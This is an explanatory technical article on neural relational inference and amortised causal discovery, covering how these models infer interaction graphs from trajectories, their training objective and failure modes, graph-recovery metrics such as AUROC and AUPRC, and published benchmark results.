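# Inferring which entities influence which: neural relational inference and amortised causal discovery in learned dynamics models

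## What does it mean to ask which entities influence which?

Neural relational inference (NRI) and amortised causal discovery (ACD) are machine-learning methods for studying interacting things, such as particles, the joints of a walking body, basketball players or brain regions. Each method takes recordings of how these things move or change, and learns to predict what comes next while inferring a graph of which ones influence which. *Neural Relational Inference for Interacting Systems* (Kipf, Fetaya and colleagues, 2018) introduced NRI, and *Amortized Causal Discovery* (Löwe, Madras and colleagues, 2020) adapted its design to the search for causes. The graph is appealing because a person can read its few nodes and arrows, compare them with textbook physics, and object if one looks wrong, whereas a neural network that predicts well usually consists of numbers that nobody can interpret.

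In simulations that Kipf and colleagues ran, five particles move in a plane, and each pair has an even chance of being joined by an invisible spring. The recordings contain only the particles' positions and velocities. If a network trained on thousands of these recordings predicts the particles' next positions accurately, it may have learned where the springs are. It may instead have learned the much simpler rule that a particle mostly keeps its present velocity over a short interval.

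Each particle is an entity, and its recorded states over time form its trajectory. A learned dynamics model is fitted to trajectories and predicts later states from earlier ones. The interaction graph has one node per entity and an edge from entity i to entity j when i directly influences j. If particle 1 pulls particle 2 and particle 2 pulls particle 3, particle 1 will eventually disturb particle 3, but the graph has no edge between them because this influence is indirect. Edges can also have a type, such as "attracts" or "repels", and one type may stand for "no edge".

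There are really three graphs in this story. One belongs to the real system and records where the springs are. Another consists of the dependencies inside the learned model: which particles' states make a difference to its prediction for a given particle. The last is the graph that the method reports. It would be convenient if they always agreed, and they don't. Kipf and colleagues also simulated charged particles, which attract or repel one another, and found that NRI predicted them about as well as a model that had the true graph, while getting only 82.6% of the edges right. Their explanation is that distant particles barely affect each other, so a wrong edge between them costs almost nothing. (The match is closest one step ahead. Twenty steps ahead, NRI's squared error was about 24% higher than with the true graph.)

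Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a starker case in *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference*. On a simulated network of 100 interacting genes, a general-purpose forecasting model called MTGNN had the lowest root-mean-square prediction error of all the methods they tested. MTGNN also learns a graph, but that graph ranked true edges above non-edges no more often than chance.

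### Message passing

Most models in this field use graph neural networks, which compute by passing messages along edges. Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics*, explain the idea with a spring that ties a moving mass to a fixed object. The fixed object is the sender and the mass is the receiver. One function computes the spring's effect from both objects' states and the spring constant. A separate function then computes the mass's next state from its current state and that effect.

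With more entities the same two steps run over a whole graph. In the notation of Kipf and colleagues, slightly simplified:

$$\text{node to edge:}\quad h_{(i,j)} = f_e(h_i,\, h_j,\, x_{(i,j)})$$

$$\text{edge to node:}\quad h_j' = f_v\Big(\sum_{i \in N_j} h_{(i,j)},\; x_j\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector that currently represents entity i, $x_{(i,j)}$ holds any known features of the edge, $x_j$ holds the features of entity j, and $N_j$ is the set of entities with an edge into j. Both $f_e$ and $f_v$ are small neural networks. Suppose springs tie particle 3 to particles 1 and 5. The node-to-edge step computes one message from the states of particles 1 and 3 and another from the states of particles 5 and 3. The edge-to-node step adds the two messages and uses the total to update particle 3. Particles 2 and 4 don't affect this update because no edge leads from them to particle 3.

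Because addition ignores order, the numbering of the particles does not affect the result. The same $f_e$ is applied to every edge and the same $f_v$ to every node, so a trained model can run on a system of a different size. Battaglia and colleagues trained on systems of six gravitating bodies and tested on three, six and twelve. A single round of messages carries information only between neighbours, but after a second round, information from its neighbours' neighbours also reaches each entity. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) described the scheme in general terms, as a message function followed by an update function, and identified at least eight earlier models as instances of it.

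### Implicit and explicit relations

Message passing requires a graph, which Battaglia and colleagues supplied as an input. For a string of masses and springs they listed the actual connections, but for bouncing balls they included every ordered pair of objects, although each ball was involved in a collision on less than 1% of time steps. The message function therefore had to learn that two balls affect each other only when they touch. It learned this well enough to produce realistic simulations, but the all-pairs graph did not show which balls had collided.

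Kipf and colleagues call models of this kind implicit. Every entity sends messages to every other, and what the network has learned about which entities influence which is stored in the message function or in attention weights that scale the messages. An explicit model instead represents the graph separately, gives each pair of entities a definite edge type, and uses the graph to make its predictions. This lets the modeller build in a prior belief, for instance that most pairs do not interact, and draw the graph that the model infers.

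On the springs, the explicit graph also made predictions more accurate. Twenty steps ahead, the mean squared error was 0.0063 for the all-pairs version, 0.000021 with an inferred graph, and 0.000007 with the true graph. On basketball tracking data, however, the model with an inferred graph did no better than the all-pairs version. An explicit graph therefore doesn't reliably improve prediction, and the reason to prefer one has to be what its edges mean.

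### Three readings of an edge

A researcher who draws an arrow from particle 1 to particle 2 could be making any of these claims:

- Particle 1 helps predict particle 2.
- The model uses particle 1 when it predicts particle 2.
- Changing particle 1 would change particle 2.

The claim about prediction has a standard formal version, Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger, who published it in 1969. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on causal discovery from time series, state it through the variance of what remains unpredictable. Series X Granger-causes series Y if

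$$\mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1} \mid X_{\le t}, Y_{\le t}, Z_{\le t}) < \mathrm{Var}(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_{\le t}, Z_{\le t})$$

and this holds whichever other recorded series are put in the place of Z. In words, X's past must improve the forecast of Y even for someone who already has Y's own past and everything else on record. Granger's original test fits two linear models of Y, one with X's past and one without, and checks whether the extra terms earn their place.

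Löwe and colleagues use a version of Granger causality for nonlinear systems. Let each series follow $x_j^{t+1} = g_j(x_1^{\le t}, \dots, x_N^{\le t}) + \varepsilon_j^{t+1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent noise. Then i Granger-causes j if some change to i's past, with the other inputs held fixed, changes the output of $g_j$. In practice $g_j$ is unknown, so researchers fit a network to approximate it and can only check whether the network's output depends on i's past.

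A claim about influence in the model concerns the network's computation, not the world. Anyone with the network can test it by changing particle 1's state in the input and checking whether the prediction for particle 2 changes. A network that simply predicts that each particle will keep its present velocity ignores particle 1, even if a stiff spring joins the two. ACD ties its reported graph to this kind of influence by design. When the reported type is "no edge", the message is zero, so nothing passes directly from i to j. But a reported edge doesn't guarantee influence, because the message function can send a constant, which carries no information about the sender.

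The claim about change is the causal one, and stating it exactly takes two more ideas, structural causal models and interventions. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (Hasan, Hossain and Gani, 2023) defines a structural causal model as a set of background variables that the model leaves unexplained, a probability distribution over them, a set of variables that the model explains, and a function for each explained variable that sets its value. X is a direct cause of Y if X appears in the function that sets Y. An intervention overrides one of these functions. The intervention written do(X = x) holds X at the value x and deletes every edge into X, while the rest of the system runs as before. For the particles, this means gripping particle 1 and holding it somewhere. What happens next can differ from what happens when particle 1 drifts to that spot without intervention,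 because whatever pushed it there may also be pushing its neighbours.

An edge from i to j in the interaction graph means that, with the current states of all other entities held fixed, a different current state of i would lead to a different next state of j. This is narrower than influence over time, since gripping particle 1 will eventually disturb everything downstream of it, including entities it has no direct edge to.

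According to Löwe and colleagues, the predictive and causal readings pick out the same edges when the data include every relevant variable and no influence acts within a single time step. A hidden confounder, such as an unrecorded sixth particle that pulls first on particle 1 and then on particle 2, breaks this equivalence, and some deterministic systems can too. The first condition is demanding, and *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (2026) observes that methods in this family generally assume that every entity they model has a recorded trajectory. Butler and colleagues add that some researchers instead use an edge to mean that two series behave synchronously, and they advise readers to check which definition a method assumes before choosing it.

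A full graph of influences over time has a separate node for every entity at every moment. Its arrows only run forward in time, so it has no cycles, but it becomes unmanageable for all but the shortest recordings. A summary graph collapses it to one node per entity, with an edge from p to q if p influences q at any time and any delay. Cycles can then appear, and they always do for springs, because two connected particles each affect the other a moment later. NRI and ACD infer graphs with one node per entity, so a cycle in their output is not a sign of error, even though much of the causal-discovery literature requires graphs without cycles. The summary graph also drops the delays. *CausalCompass* (2026), a benchmark for causal discovery, allows edges with zero delay between different variables, while Löwe and colleagues rule them out, so the same summary graph can rest on different assumptions.

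### Graphs as latent codes

N entities have $2^{N(N-1)}$ possible directed graphs, about a million for five particles and more than $10^{27}$ for ten, which is too many to try them all. NRI and the main version of ACD avoid this search by using a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes as two coupled models that support each other in training. The encoder takes the data x and outputs probabilities $q(z \mid x)$ for a latent code z, a set of variables not in the data. The decoder takes a code and assigns a probability $p(x \mid z)$ to the data. Here x is a trajectory and z is the graph, with one edge type for each ordered pair of entities.

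Training adjusts both networks to raise a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the trajectory using graphs sampled from the encoder. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's probabilities move away from a prior $p(z)$, which the modeller picks in advance. For walking motion, Kipf and colleagues used a prior that gave "no edge" a probability of 0.91. $\mathcal{L}$ is called a lower bound because it can never exceed $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the data under the model with all possible graphs taken into account.

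This formula does not include the true springs. Training rewards any code that helps the decoder and stays near the prior, so whether the code matches the springs has to be tested separately.

Kingma and Welling also explain the word "amortised". Older variational methods fit a separate set of probabilities to each data case, whereas an encoder uses one set of parameters for all of them, so a new case needs only one pass through the network. A trained encoder can therefore take a recording of five new particles with differently placed springs and return a graph at once. The method of Sun and colleagues instead fits one matrix of edge weights to one system, so a new system needs a new fit.

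### Scoring a recovered graph

In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true graph and can compare the inferred graph with it. The method usually gives each pair a score, and pairs above some threshold become edges. Precision is the share of these inferred edges that are true, and recall is the share of true edges that are inferred. To avoid picking a threshold, researchers report the area under a curve that covers all thresholds. AUROC is the probability that a random true edge scores higher than a random non-edge, so chance gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and its chance level is the share of pairs that are true edges.

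AUROC tends to make a method look good when edges are scarce. Ten entities make 90 ordered pairs. Suppose a dense system has 48 true edges and a sparse one has 6, and that in both the method ranks one non-edge in fourteen above all the true edges and every other non-edge below them.

| | Dense system | Sparse system |
|---|---|---|
| True edges | 48 | 6 |
| Non-edges | 42 | 84 |
| Non-edges ranked above every true edge | 3 | 6 |
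| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| AUPRC (as average precision) | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Chance level of AUPRC | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| True edges if one draws the right number of top pairs | 45 of 48 | 0 of 6 |

The AUROC is identical. In the dense system the drawn graph is nearly perfect, and in the sparse one every arrow is wrong.

Published results show the same gap. Sun and colleagues scored pairs in a simulated network of 100 coupled oscillators by mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, and got an AUROC of 0.90 but an AUPRC of 0.13. Biological networks can be even sparser. In four gene-regulation datasets tabulated in *KINDLE* (2025), true edges make up between 0.65% and 1.15% of the candidates. *Evaluating Link Prediction Methods* (2015) warns that in networks with millions of nodes, the highest precision a method reaches can still be a small fraction even when its AUROC is 0.99.

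Many authors conclude that AUPRC is simply the better measure for imbalanced data, and *KINDLE* says as much. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute this with a pair of formulas. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen true edge and FPR(t) the share of non-edges that score above it. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{FPR}(t)]$$

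$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = 1 - P(\text{non-edge})\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathrm{FPR}(t)}{P(\text{score} > t)}\right]$$

Apart from the fixed share of non-edges, AUPRC differs from AUROC only in the denominator, which is small near the top of the ranking. AUPRC therefore gives the most weight to mistakes among the highest-scoring pairs, while AUROC weights all mistakes equally. On this argument, the choice of metric should depend on what the scores are for, and the scarcity of positives isn't enough to decide it.

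People reading an interaction graph generally look at the top-scoring arrows, so false arrows there are the most harmful. That favours AUPRC, but its chance level rises with the density of the graph, so an AUPRC of 0.35 can represent more skill in a sparse system than 0.6 does in a dense one. McDermott and colleagues also prove that, when positives are rare enough in one subgroup, the correction that raises AUPRC most will be in the subgroup where they are more common. In a network with a few highly connected hubs and a sparsely connected periphery, a method could therefore improve its AUPRC mostly by getting the hubs right.

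## How does neural relational inference recover a graph from trajectories?

NRI's encoder gives each possible edge a probability, which serves as the score for thresholding or ranking edges. Only the decoder's predictions can correct these probabilities. If a wrong graph makes the predictions worse, training pushes the encoder towards a better one. But the two networks can also predict well with a meaningless graph, and much of the design in Kipf and colleagues is meant to prevent this. *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, from September 2026, still uses NRI as the component that infers the graph and predicts the motion.

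### The encoder

The encoder can't know in advance which particles interact, so it passes messages over a graph that joins all of them. For five particles this graph has 20 directed edges, one for each ordered pair, and the encoder has to assign a type to every one. It does so in four steps:

$$h_j^1 = f_{\text{emb}}(x_j)$$

$$h_{(i,j)}^1 = f_e^1(h_i^1,\, h_j^1)$$

$$h_j^2 = f_v^1\Big(\sum_{i \neq j} h_{(i,j)}^1\Big)$$

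$$h_{(i,j)}^2 = f_e^2(h_i^2,\, h_j^2)$$

The input $x_j$ is the whole trajectory of particle j. In the spring simulations, it has 49 time steps with two position and two velocity coordinates each, or 196 numbers, which $f_{\text{emb}}$ turns into a vector of 256. The second line computes a vector for each pair of particles. For each particle, the third line adds up the vectors of all the pairs that lead into it, and the last line computes a new vector for each pair. These final vectors, or messages, are the output, and each $h_{(i,j)}^2$ holds one number, called a logit, for each edge type. Most graph networks use messages only as an intermediate step in updating the nodes.

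The encoder's second line already gives every pair a vector, but $h_{(i,j)}^1$ depends only on the trajectories of i and j. Suppose springs join particle 3 to both particle 1 and particle 2, with no spring between 1 and 2. Particle 3 pulls on both, so their paths may bend together, and a network given only those two paths could easily mistake this for a spring. After the summing step, each particle's vector contains information about the whole system, so the second pass can take particle 3 into account when it processes the pair (1, 2). Kipf and colleagues describe this as disentangling several interactions while still computing only with pairs. Their code also feeds the first-pass pair vector to the final step, preserving the direct comparison of the two paths.

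A softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

$$q(z_{ij} = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(h_{(i,j),k}^2)}{\sum_{m} \exp(h_{(i,j),m}^2)}$$

NRI gives each ordered pair its own probabilities and draws each edge type independently. The edge from 1 to 2 therefore need not match the edge from 2 to 1, as *Factorised Neural Relational Inference for Multi-Interaction Systems* (Webb, Day and colleagues, 2019) points out, although a real spring always acts on both objects it connects.

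For charged particles and oscillators, Kipf and colleagues replaced the initial fully connected layers with a convolutional network. It first pairs the two trajectories, then slides filters along them in time and learns how much weight to give each moment. The weighting matters because two charged particles may influence each other strongly only during a brief close encounter, and averaging evenly over the recording would dilute the evidence of that influence.

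NRI examines every pair of entities, so the memory it needs scales with the batch size times the square of the number of entities, according to *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting* (2021). The paper describes NRI as practical for up to about 50 entities, which form 2,450 ordered pairs.

### Sampling a graph

If the edge from particle 1 to particle 3 has two possible types, "no edge" and "spring", with logits (0, 2), the softmax gives probabilities of about (0.12, 0.88). NRI has to draw a type from these probabilities to give the decoder a graph. Training adjusts a network according to how a tiny change in each of its numbers would change the final error. But raising the spring logit from 2 to 2.001 almost certainly leaves the draw unchanged, so the error stays the same and the encoder learns nothing.

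In November 2016, *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh) and *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole) proposed the same way round this. It builds on an older trick, which adds a separate random number $g = -\log(-\log u)$ to each logit, where u is uniform between 0 and 1, and picks the type with the largest total. These random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, and this choice of noise makes the procedure pick each type with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is now in g, which doesn't depend on the encoder, so for a given g the draw is a deterministic function of the logits.

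Picking the largest is still a hard decision, with a slope of zero almost everywhere. So the last move is to soften it with another softmax:

$$z_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{h_{(i,j)}^2 + g}{\tau}\right)$$

$\tau$ is the temperature, which Kipf and colleagues set to 0.5. If the noise for our edge is (0.5, −0.3), the totals are (0.5, 1.7). Dividing by 0.5 gives (1.0, 3.4), and the softmax of that is about (0.08, 0.92), so the sampled edge is about 8% "no edge" and 92% "spring". The blend varies with the noise, and "no edge" has the larger share in about 12% of draws.

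The same noise gives quite different samples at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Sample (no edge, spring) | Rise in spring share per unit rise in spring logit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.44, 0.56) | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | (0.08, 0.92) | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | (0.000006, 0.999994) | 0.00006 |

At a temperature of 5, the decoder trains on edges that are about half spring and half no spring. At 0.1, the sample is almost a discrete choice, as in the real system, but changing the logit barely changes the sample unless the two totals (logit plus noise) are nearly tied, when the slope can reach 2.5. The training gradients at low temperature are therefore mostly near zero and occasionally large. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes this trade-off as low bias but high variance at smaller temperatures.

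The temperature doesn't affect which type has the largest share in a sample. Maddison and colleagues prove that rounding a sample to its largest entry gives back the original probabilities at any temperature, so "spring" has the larger share in 88% of draws whether $\tau$ is 5 or 0.1. At test time, Kipf and colleagues draw discrete types instead of blends. For the walking data, they also use discrete types during training and compute only the gradients from the softened version, a variant known as the straight-through estimator.

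The choice of gradient estimator can affect the inferred graph. *GraIP* (2026), a benchmark for methods that infer graphs from data, reran NRI on ten particles connected by springs and got 98.3% of edges right with the straight-through estimator, but 91.6% with I-MLE. Sun and colleagues avoid sampling because they found that the noise or a temperature schedule worked badly with their equation solver.

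### The decoder

The decoder takes the current states and the sampled graph, and predicts the next states:

$$\tilde h_{(i,j)}^t = \sum_k z_{ij,k}\; \tilde f_e^k(x_i^t,\, x_j^t)$$

$$\mu_j^{t+1} = x_j^t + \tilde f_v\Big(\sum_{i \neq j} \tilde h_{(i,j)}^t,\; x_j^t\Big)$$

The decoder has a separate message network $\tilde f_e^k$ for each edge type k and weights their outputs by the sampled edge. Suppose the "no edge" type sends nothing, and the spring network, given the present states of particles 1 and 3, outputs (−0.40, 0.10). (Real messages have 256 entries.) With our sample of (0.08, 0.92), the message from 1 to 3 is 0.08 × (0, 0) + 0.92 × (−0.40, 0.10), or about (−0.37, 0.09). The decoder adds this to the messages particle 3 receives from the other three particles, then computes a change in particle 3's state and adds it to the present state.

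This is how the prediction error reaches the encoder. If particle 3 moved a little further towards particle 1 than the decoder predicted, a stronger message would have reduced the error. By the table above, raising the spring logit by 0.1 would raise the spring's share by about 0.015. Training makes a small adjustment of this kind for every edge in every simulation. Because all the simulations share one encoder, it learns which features of a pair of paths indicate a spring.

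(The formula printed in the 2018 paper leaves $x_j^t$ out of $\tilde f_v$, but the code includes it. A particle with no incoming messages needs it in order to keep moving, since otherwise every such particle would shift by the same fixed amount.)

The decoder models each entity's next state as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_j^{t+1}$ and fixed variance $\sigma^2$. It uses only the current state, which is enough for simulated particles because their positions, velocities and springs determine what happens next. Predicting how a person walks or a basketball player runs a play takes more history, so Kipf and colleagues give each entity a hidden vector that carries information from step to step. A gated recurrent unit (a small network that learns how much of its old memory to keep) updates this vector from the incoming messages and the current state. The messages are computed from the hidden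 vectors, so what one player did a second ago can affect the prediction for another player now.

### What the objective rewards

With these parts in place, the evidence lower bound takes a concrete form. When the prior treats all edge types as equally likely, training maximises

$$-\sum_j \sum_{t=2}^{T} \frac{\lVert x_j^t - \mu_j^t \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} H\big(q(z_{ij} \mid x)\big) \;+\; \text{const}$$

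The sum on the left rewards accurate prediction. The sum on the right rewards uncertainty about edge types, because H, the entropy of an edge's probabilities, is largest when all types are equally likely. Assigning high probability to one edge type therefore increases the objective only if it raises the first sum by more than it lowers the second.

For our edge, moving the probabilities from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.12, 0.88) in favour of "spring" lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.37, which adds about 0.33 to the loss. The loss still falls overall if this change lowers the total squared error by more than about $0.66\,\sigma^2$. The modeller picks the variance $\sigma^2$, and so determines how much the predictions must improve to justify a more confident edge probability.

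Under a uniform prior, an equally strong lean towards "no edge" has the same penalty, so nothing in this objective favours a sparse graph. To get one, the modeller reserves a type for "no edge", gives it no message network, so its message is always zero, and raises its prior probability. With a prior of (0.91, 0.09), the penalty for our edge at (0.12, 0.88) rises from 0.33 to 1.77, while the penalty for an edge at (0.88, 0.12) is only 0.005. The model therefore benefits from adding an edge only if it improves the trajectory predictions enough to offset the larger penalty.

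For the walking data, Kipf and colleagues used a prior of 0.91 on "no edge" and 0.03 on each of three other edge types. The training loss therefore penalises a confident edge of any one type by 3.4 nats more than a confident "no edge", regardless of how the body moves. They said they chose this prior because sparse graphs are easier to visualise. A missing edge may therefore mean that the influence is absent, or that it is too weak to outweigh the penalty. Reserving a "no edge" type also doesn't guarantee a sparse graph, since on the basketball data it led the model to connect all the players.

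Webb and colleagues tested how much of this probabilistic machinery NRI needs by removing the sampling and the entropy term, so that the encoder simply outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of interaction. On particles with both springs and charges, this simpler version labelled 88.8% of pairs correctly for both interactions, compared with 89.1% for NRI, and it predicted trajectories better ten and twenty steps ahead. They conclude that the variational form isn't necessary for good performance. Their results support this for prediction, but the case is weaker for recovering graphs, because when they added a third kind of force, the simpler version's accuracy fell to 45.1% and NRI's to 57.9%.

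### Decoders that ignore the graph

The most obvious way for NRI to fail is for the decoder to stop using the graph. If a spring accelerates a particle by $a$ and the recorded steps are $\Delta t$ apart, a decoder that assumes constant velocity misplaces the particle by $\tfrac{1}{2}a\,\Delta t^2$ after one step, which is tiny when $\Delta t$ is small. One baseline in the 2018 paper is a recurrent network that processes each particle in isolation, so it has no information about the springs. Its mean squared error one step ahead was only 0.0000023.

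If the decoder does not use the graph, the prediction term no longer depends on the encoder's probabilities. Only the entropy term still affects them, and it moves every edge's probabilities back to the prior. The model then predicts the next time step well, but its graph carries no information.

The first of Kipf and colleagues' two remedies is to make the decoder predict ten steps at a time. It receives the true state at step 1, then works from its own predictions until it receives the true state again at step 11. If the pull stays roughly constant, the position error from ignoring it grows with the square of the elapsed time. After ten steps the error is 100 times as large as after one, and the squared error is 10,000 times as large. The baseline that treats each particle in isolation shows the same pattern, with an error about 2,000 times larger at twenty steps than at one.

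The recurrent decoder needs a different schedule because jumping back to the true path every ten steps would leave artefacts in its memory. It receives true states for most of the recording and takes its own predictions as input only for the final part.

The other remedy is to use a separate message network for each edge type. A single message network takes the edge type as an input and can learn to give it no weight. With separate networks, the decoder can ignore the edge type only if all the networks compute the same function, which is much less likely to happen by accident.

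These measures reduce the risk but do not remove it. Kipf and colleagues report that learning rates well above the 0.0005 they used often still produced decoders that ignored the graph.

The evidence that multi-step prediction is essential is more mixed than the argument suggests. Xiao, Singh and Yu (2020), in *Dynamic Relational Inference in Multi-Agent Trajectories*, trained NRI on the springs in two ways. Under "teacher forcing" the decoder receives the true state at every step, so it only ever predicts one step ahead. In the "auto-regressive" version it continues from its own predictions. They repeated this with shorter and shorter sequences and measured the share of edges that NRI got right:

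| Steps predicted | Teacher forcing | Auto-regressive |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 99% | 99% |
| 20 | 65% | 81% |
| 8 | 63% | 80% |
| 4 | 54% | 69% |

Training the decoder to continue from its own predictions clearly helped on short sequences but made no difference on 40-step sequences, where one-step training found nearly all the springs. NRI can therefore fall back on the constant-velocity shortcut, but it doesn't have to when each recording contains enough data. The drop in accuracy on shorter sequences is harder to interpret, because Xiao and colleagues shortened both the encoder's input and the sequence the decoder predicts. Some of the drop may come from the encoder having less data. Lack of encoder capacity wasn't the cause, since a larger encoder did no better.

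Long predictions also let errors accumulate. *Neural Relational Inference with Efficient Message Passing Mechanisms* (2021) notes that a decoder which sees only the current state has trouble preventing this, and gives the decoder some history. *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* (Kofinas, Nagaraja and Gavves, 2021) instead trains a successor model to predict one step ahead throughout, using teacher forcing. Researchers who build on NRI haven't settled on one training schedule.

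### Graphs that store the trajectory

In the opposite failure, the decoder relies heavily on the graph, but the graph doesn't describe interactions. In the original training routine for the simulations, the encoder reads the same 49 steps that the decoder must reproduce. Webb and colleagues found that the encoder can use the edge types to store a compressed copy of the trajectory, which the decoder unpacks. Drawing those edges as arrows would then be meaningless.

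The severity of this problem depends on how much information the graph can hold. Five particles have 20 edges between them, so with two edge types the graph can hold 20 bits, which isn't much room for a trajectory. Webb and colleagues studied systems with up to three kinds of force at once. NRI needs a separate edge type for every combination of forces, so three forces require eight types, and the same 20 edges can then hold 60 bits. They report that the problem gets worse as this capacity grows, and that without a fix, edge accuracy often failed to rise above chance.

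The encoder reads the first half of the recording and the decoder predicts the second half, so a compressed copy of the first half is of little use to the decoder. The graph is still useful because the springs connect the same objects in both halves. Models that had encoded such a copy instead of the graph were also easy to spot in testing, because they could reproduce trajectories that the encoder had read but couldn't predict new ones. This method assumes that the interactions stay fixed for the whole recording. If a spring snaps halfway through, a graph that is correct for the first half will be wrong for the second.

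### What the 2018 experiments recovered

Kipf and colleagues tested graph recovery on three simulated systems, using versions of each with five and ten objects. For each system, they generated 50,000 simulations for training and 10,000 each for validation and testing. Every simulation had its own randomly drawn interactions.

- **Springs.** The particles described earlier, each pair with a 50% chance of a spring, bounce off the walls of a box. A spring pulls with a force proportional to the distance.
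- **Charged particles.** Each particle has a positive or negative charge at random. Every pair interacts, with a force that fades with the square of the distance, and the task is to tell attraction from repulsion.
- **Kuramoto oscillators.** Each oscillator cycles at its own natural frequency, and each pair has a 50% chance of a coupling through which their phases influence each other.

Kipf and colleagues used two edge types in every NRI experiment but reserved one for "no edge" only in the oscillator system. In the other two systems, the learned types had no labels, so they matched them to the true relations in whichever order gave the higher accuracy. They did not otherwise use the true graphs, and chose which version of the trained model to keep by its prediction error on the validation simulations.

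The table gives the percentage of edges each method labelled correctly, averaged over five runs. Guessing would get about 50%.

| | Springs, 5 | Charged, 5 | Kuramoto, 5 | Springs, 10 | Charged, 10 | Kuramoto, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of paths | 52.4 | 55.8 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 59.3 |
| Correlation of LSTM states | 52.7 | 54.2 | 54.4 | 54.9 | 52.7 | 56.2 |
| NRI with the true simulator as decoder | 99.8 | 59.6 | – | 98.2 | 53.7 | – |
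| NRI | 99.9 | 82.1 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 70.8 | 75.7 |
| Encoder trained on true graphs | 99.9 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 97.1 |

(For five charged particles, the text of the paper gives 82.6% where its table has 82.1%.)

These results date from 2018, and the method's inventors chose the systems. When *GraIP* reran the spring and charged-particle experiments in January 2026, however, NRI scored within three percentage points of the original figures in all four cases.

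NRI recovers the graph almost perfectly in spring simulations. With ten particles, it gets fewer than two of the 90 directed edges wrong on average. Kipf and colleagues also tested the model trained on five particles on 1,000 simulations with no springs, and it correctly labelled 98.4% of the edges as "no interaction". It probably didn't memorise that case, since only about one training simulation in a thousand would have had no springs by chance. When the simulations included a weaker spring as a third edge type, NRI labelled 99.2% of the edges correctly.

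The correlation baselines did little better than guessing, even though Kipf and colleagues used the true graphs to choose the best threshold for them. One baseline correlates the raw paths, and the other correlates the final internal states of a recurrent network (an LSTM) that processes each path separately. Simple measures of dependence can still work well on this task. On a ten-node spring network that Sun and colleagues simulated, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for NRI.

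Kipf and colleagues gave the model three numbers per oscillator: the speed at which its phase is changing, the sine of the phase, and the natural frequency. In the Kuramoto equation, the speed equals the natural frequency plus the total influence of the other oscillators. Subtracting the natural frequency from the speed therefore gives the total influence on each oscillator at every moment, and the encoder only has to work out which oscillators it comes from. In Sun and colleagues' version, where each oscillator's state is a single number, NRI scored close to chance. The two set-ups may well differ in other ways that matter, but a score of 96% for oscillators doesn't measure how well NRI does on recordings of phases alone.

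The bottom row of the table shows the same kind of encoder trained directly on the true graphs. Its accuracy barely drops with ten objects, at 94.6% on charges and 97.1% on oscillators. NRI falls to 70.8% and 75.7%, which for the charges means about 26 wrong edges out of 90. So the trajectories contain the information needed to recover the graph, and an encoder of this design can extract it. NRI does worse because its training objective, predicting the motion, doesn't penalise wrong edges enough to teach the encoder the right ones, at least for distant charges.

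A more accurate decoder does not always fix this, as the row with the true simulator shows. Kipf and colleagues replaced the learned decoder with the exact equations of motion, so that the encoder only had to learn the graph. This worked as well as the learned decoder on springs, but on charges accuracy dropped to 59.6%, little better than guessing. It dropped because the simulation caps the very large forces between charges that come close together. Once a force is at its cap, a small change in the graph no longer changes the outcome, so the encoder gets no gradient to learn from. *GraIP* found the same result for five charges, where the simulator got 52.6% of edges correct and the learned decoder 84.8%, even though the simulator had the lower prediction error.

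## How does amortised causal discovery extend this to directed influence?

In Kipf and colleagues' spring and oscillator simulations, every connection ran both ways, so if particle 1 pulled particle 2, particle 2 pulled back. NRI gives each direction its own probability, but those experiments could not show whether it gets directions right, which matters a great deal for finding causes. Unlike NRI, most methods for finding causes in time series fit a new model to every system.

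### One fit per system

Tank, Shojaie and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Granger Causality for Nonlinear Time Series*, train a separate small network to predict each series. Its inputs are the last K values of all the series, and its first layer computes

$$h_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K} W^{k} x_{t-k} + b\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Column j of $W^k$ holds every weight through which series j's value k steps ago enters the network. If column j is zero at every delay, series j cannot affect the prediction, so in the fitted model it does not Granger-cause the series being predicted. One joint network for all the series would make this hard to read off, because its outputs would share hidden units.

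Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so Tank and colleagues add a penalty. For series i, training minimises

$$\sum_t \big(x_{i,t} - g_i(x_{t-1}, \dots, x_{t-K})\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \big\lVert (W^1_{:j}, \dots, W^K_{:j}) \big\rVert$$

The penalty treats all of series j's weights as one group, and the optimiser can set a whole group to exactly zero. A larger $\lambda$ removes more edges. Non-zero weights could also cancel each other out, leaving series j with no influence, but the penalty makes that unlikely. On the milder of two settings of a simulated climate model, the method's AUROC was 0.957 with 500 time steps and 0.991 with 1,000.

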